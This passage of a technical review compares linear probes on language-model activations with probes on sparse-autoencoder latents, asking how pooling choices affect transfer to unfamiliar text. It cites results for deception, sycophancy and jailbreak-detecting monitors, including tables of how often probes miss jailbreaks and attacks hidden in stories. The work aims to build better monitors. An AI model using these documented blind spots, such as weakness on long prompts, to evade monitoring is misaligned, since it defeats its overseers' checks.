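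The choice of scale also matters, because AUC cannot exceed 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.989 multiplies the number of misordered pairs by 11, while an equal fall from 0.900 to 0.890 multiplies it by only 1.1. In the invented example, misordered pairs increase by a factor of 2.5 for both last-token probes, 6 for the max-pooled dense probe and 10 for the max-pooled SAE probe. On this scale the interaction remains, but the SAE no longer has a separate effect. A study should therefore publish all eight scores, not just the losses.

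### What the three central studies measured

| Probe | Bricken and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, one token | Held-out and OOD | Held-out and OOD | Not reported separately |
| Activations, pooled | Held-out and OOD | Held-out only | Not reported separately |
| Latents, one token | Held-out and OOD | Held-out and OOD | Not reported separately |
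| Latents, pooled | Held-out and OOD | Held-out only | Not reported separately |

Smith and colleagues compared activations with latents on both kinds of text but did not report separate scores for max-pooling and for reading a fixed token.

Bricken and colleagues measured all eight combinations on their 18-layer model and published the scores as a bar chart. They describe the reversal on human prompts for activations and latents together, without saying whether it was larger for latents, which is what the interaction measures. They also had only one set of human prompts, so even a precise estimate would apply to a single task and a single change of source.

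The pooled dense probe was also a weak control, because it took the maximum of each raw dimension across tokens. If this obscures more of the useful signal on unfamiliar text, the dense probe's performance will drop too much, and the measured interaction between pooling and input type will be too small. Max-pooling could then seem to harm both inputs equally, even though a better dense probe would have shown that it mainly harms latents.

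Averaging, taking the maximum of the token scores, and attention pooling can each be applied in the same way to activations and latents. Averaging is especially useful for separating two effects of max-pooling. Switching from the last token to the average shows the effect of using the whole text, and switching from the average to the maximum shows the effect of taking the maximum.

The MultiMax probe is the closest dense equivalent to max-pooled SAE latents. However, it learns only 10 or 20 directions from the labelled examples, while the SAE provides thousands learned without labels.

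### From spam emails to spam text messages

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, includes probes for almost the whole crossed design, although the study was designed to test whether a probe can learn from very few examples of bad behaviour when examples of normal behaviour are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to recognise spam in a collection of emails and tested them on other emails and on text messages.

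The main experiment used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 408. The SAE probes used the 1,024 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. The experiment tested dense probes, SAE probes and a simpler classifier that compares a text with the average of each class. Each used four ways of combining tokens: the last token, the average, the maximum, and a weighted sum that gives more weight to large values. An attention probe on activations brought the total to 13 kinds of probe.

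The paper's discussion of the text-message results compares training sets containing 1,750 harmless emails with sets containing equal numbers of spam and harmless emails, but doesn't cover pooling. It averages results over the five best probes. With 1 to 10 spam examples, the extra harmless emails raised AUC by 0.045 on emails but only 0.012 on text messages. With 50 to 150 examples, they made no difference to AUC on emails and lowered it by 0.011 on text messages. These averages combine different inputs and ways of reading, so they can't separate the effect of pooling from that of the SAE. The paper shows the scores of individual probes as plots.

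Those plots need careful interpretation, partly because the researchers used the same penalty strength for every way of combining tokens. Averages of latents are much smaller than maxima. A latent active on only one of 500 tokens needs a weight 500 times as large to have the same effect after averaging, which makes the L1 penalty on that weight 500 times as large too. Unless the researchers rescaled the inputs, a fixed penalty strength therefore favours max-pooled latents over averaged ones. They also tuned the penalties in supplementary experiments, but they report those results only for emails and a test of honesty, not for text messages.

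The experiments with 50 to 150 spam examples are a better test of transfer than those with very few. With a single spam email, the selection rule mostly picks the latents that happen to be most active in that email, and there are many more of these with max-pooling than with the last token. A poor result for max-pooled SAE probes with so few examples would therefore be partly due to scarce data.

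Text messages are also usually shorter than emails, so max-pooled latents will tend to be active in a smaller share of texts than during training. Kramár and colleagues studied the opposite change, from shorter to longer prompts. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only messages that Gemma classified correctly when prompted. This is sensible if the aim is to detect information the model has, but it leaves out messages that Gemma misclassifies, which may be more common in an unfamiliar format.

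Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments with synthetic data bear on Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that max-pooled probes overfit to machine-written prompts. They had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on 1 to 10 real examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Performance fell when they multiplied the number by 10 or 20, which they interpret as overfitting to the language model's style. SAE probes were an exception and kept improving on real emails. This is mild evidence against the idea that latents are especially prone to such overfitting, although the result isn't specific to max-pooling. On text messages, multiplying the number of examples by three to five tended to help, but larger multiples brought no consistent benefit.

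### Averaging and attention in dense probes

The main gap in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests is that they did not try pooled dense probes on unfamiliar text, but other researchers have. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for three behaviours: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and awareness of high-stakes situations, where a mistake could do serious harm. They did not use SAEs or max-pooling, but they report exact scores for the other ways of reading the activations.

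The table shows the AUC of logistic regression on familiar text, followed by the AUC on unfamiliar text:

| Unfamiliar text | Last token | Average | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: same answers with a different backstory | 0.996 → 0.818 | 1.000 → 0.974 | 1.000 → 0.989 |
| Deception: lies told in role-play | 0.996 → 0.554 | 1.000 → 0.706 | 1.000 → 0.657 |
| High stakes: real conversations | 0.968 → 0.686 | 0.993 → 0.774 | 0.996 → 0.755 |
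| Sycophancy: arithmetic | 0.975 → 0.847 | 0.970 → 0.825 | 0.974 → 0.861 |

Attention pooling had a smaller OOD loss than last-token reading in all four tests, and averaging had a smaller loss in three of them. So using the whole text doesn't generally make dense probes transfer worse. The one exception for averaging fits Bajwa and Poesio's explanation that the sycophantic and honest replies share a template and differ mainly in the last word of the answer. Averaging dilutes that word, whereas attention can learn to focus on it.

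Two choices may have favoured pooling. The researchers used an averaging probe to select the layer for each behaviour, and that layer may not be the best one for reading the last token. For the high-stakes task, they also removed the markers that separate turns, so the last-token probe read the end of the text itself. Smith and colleagues found that probing at such a marker worked about as well as probing the whole prompt, so a last-token probe that read a marker might have closed part of the gap.

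The fitting method mattered too. Bajwa and Poesio also tested probes that replace logistic regression with the direction from one class's average activation to the other's. With this method, the last-token probe had the smaller drop in all four tests. On high-stakes conversations, for example, the last-token probe fell from 0.885 to 0.687 (a drop of 0.198), while the averaging probe fell from 0.962 to 0.737 (a drop of 0.225). The averaging probe was still better on the real conversations. An experiment on pooling therefore has to keep the fitting method constant, and the size of the drop alone is a poor guide to which probe to use.

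### The maximum in dense probes

McKenzie and colleagues did include max pooling. They trained high-stakes probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts, using layer 31 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on six other collections, including real chatbot conversations, medical notes and records of AI tool use. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test texts, so the labelling rule should be roughly the same across sources.

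Attention pooling, averaging, and an average weighted towards high-scoring tokens worked best. Last-token probes consistently did poorly. Probes that took the maximum of the token scores, or of averages over 40 tokens, nearly matched the best ones only on a small set of medical conversations. The researchers explain that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, whereas a maximum favours the highest-scoring one. They think the medical conversations may be different because specific words reveal the stakes.

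This is the clearest evidence that, without an SAE, a maximum can do worse than an average on unfamiliar text. But the comparison covers only scores on the OOD collections, not how far they fell from scores on held-out text. If the maximum was also worse on the synthetic texts, it may have been a poor fit for the question from the start, as max-pooled latents were for some of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks.

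Probes that don't use max pooling can also be sensitive to single words. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its answer when they removed the word "emergency". Its accuracy hardly changed, though, when they trained it on synthetic texts of one length and tested it on others, from about 20 to about 200 words.

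Kramár and colleagues' tests on very long prompts showed how badly a maximum can fail when length changes. Their other tests used new kinds of short prompt, including known jailbreaks and attacks that a language model had hidden in a story:

| How the dense probe combines tokens | Jailbreaks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the token scores | 70.5% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
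| Maximum of a moving average of the scores | 3.0% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Attention pooling | 2.4% | 43.4% | 10.1% |
| MultiMax | 5.2% | 44.8% | 4.7% |

MultiMax and attention pooling missed similar shares of the disguised attacks, but on long prompts MultiMax raised many more false alarms while attention pooling missed most of the attacks. So length seems to be the main problem, and Kramár and colleagues' results do not support the idea that taking a maximum makes dense probes fail on every kind of unfamiliar prompt.

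The first two rows test pooling almost in isolation. The researchers trained both linear probes with averaged token scores and switched one to the maximum only for testing. They also chose a separate threshold for each. The maximum caught most of the jailbreaks that the average missed, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the average. (Judging by the percentages, there were only 61 of these conversations.) Switching to the maximum can therefore improve one kind of transfer and make another much worse.

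On in-distribution text, the choice between max pooling and attention made little difference. Kramár and colleagues reran some of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks on Gemma-2-9B, and max-pooling probes scored only about 0.005 below attention probes in median AUC. A large gap on out-of-distribution text would therefore be hard to predict from in-distribution test scores.

### Averaged scores for deception

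Work on lie detection offers a possible example of SAE probes doing worse than dense probes without max-pooling. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained several kinds of deception probe on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, including logistic regression and SAE probes. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused part of their method, describe logistic regression as the best at telling deceptive replies from unrelated conversations. The part they reused scores every token and averages the scores.

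If Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also averaged the scores of their SAE probes, max-pooling can't explain why those probes did worse. The result would agree with Kantamneni and colleagues' last-token tests, in which SAE probes usually transferred less well than dense ones. It wouldn't show whether max-pooling makes SAE probes transfer even worse.

### The case for a matched study

Comparing results across studies can't separate the effect of pooling from that of the autoencoder, because too much else differs between the studies. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this argument about two earlier papers. Gallifant and colleagues reported good results for SAE classifiers, while Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of pooled SAE probes shrank against better dense baselines. Both groups pooled tokens, so the use of pooling can't by itself explain why they disagree. Finding the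 cause would require a comparison that keeps the model, data, classifier and method of choosing latents the same.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing each SAE with the same set of rules for selecting latents, on fixed training and test data. Dense probes should receive the same labels and tuning budget. The same reasoning supports testing each SAE with each pooling method, though they don't propose this. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that promising SAE results disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

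A matched study of max-pooling could use the chat version of Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, with the two public SAEs of different widths that Smith and colleagues started from. It could train on McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic texts, because the researchers have released them and have labelled test sets from other sources. Translating held-out texts would test a change of language separately from a change of source. The study could also pair a task where the stakes depend on the whole conversation with one such as harmful intent, where a single sentence can determine the label.

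Text length needs a separate test. Researchers could extend each held-out text to about 250, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens with neutral passages, using the same passages for both classes so that the additions don't reveal the label. Half of the additions should come before the original text and half after it. The last-token probe should read the marker that closes the user's turn, because the final word will often belong to an added passage.

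Probes should be trained on each input using this marker, the average over tokens, the maximum token score, attention pooling, and max-pooling before scoring. For activations, max-pooling before scoring should include both MultiMax and the maximum of each raw dimension. Dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions, using the same methods, would help show whether the SAE has lost information or the probe has failed to use it.

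The tuning budget could be 20 settings per probe and ten training runs, with every choice based on held-out text from the training source. Probes on latents and probes on activations should each be tested with both L1 and L2 penalties. Bricken and colleagues used L1 for latents and L2 for activations, so worse performance caused by the L1 penalty could look like an effect of the SAE.

The test sets would have to be large. Suppose each has 1,000 texts, evenly split between the classes, and the AUCs are around 0.9. Each AUC then has a standard error of about 0.010. The interaction combines eight of them, so if their errors were independent, its standard error would be

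$$\sqrt{8} \times 0.010 \approx 0.03$$

An interaction of 0.05, as in the invented example, would be less than two standard errors from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 8,000 texts per test set. The actual number is probably lower, because all the probes would score the same texts and many of their errors would cancel out. Researchers could estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the texts and recalculating the interaction.

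Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| The maximum increases the loss by a similar amount for latents and for MultiMax probes, while averaging does not | The maximum itself |
| The maximum increases the loss only on lengthened texts | Sensitivity to length |
| SAE probes lose more than dense probes however they read the text, and so do probes on reconstructions | Information missing from the SAE |
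| SAE probes lose more, but probes on reconstructions do not | Split latents, exceptions or poor selection of latents |
| The maximum increases the loss much more for latents than for MultiMax probes | A combined effect, such as too many active latents to choose from |
| All the probes lose about the same amount | Spurious correlations in the training data, or a change that the language model itself handles badly |

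The answer may well depend on how the text changes. In the same study, max pooling could cause most of the loss on long documents, while the SAE could cause most of it on translations. Researchers should therefore report the interaction separately for each kind of change, because large effects could cancel out in an average.
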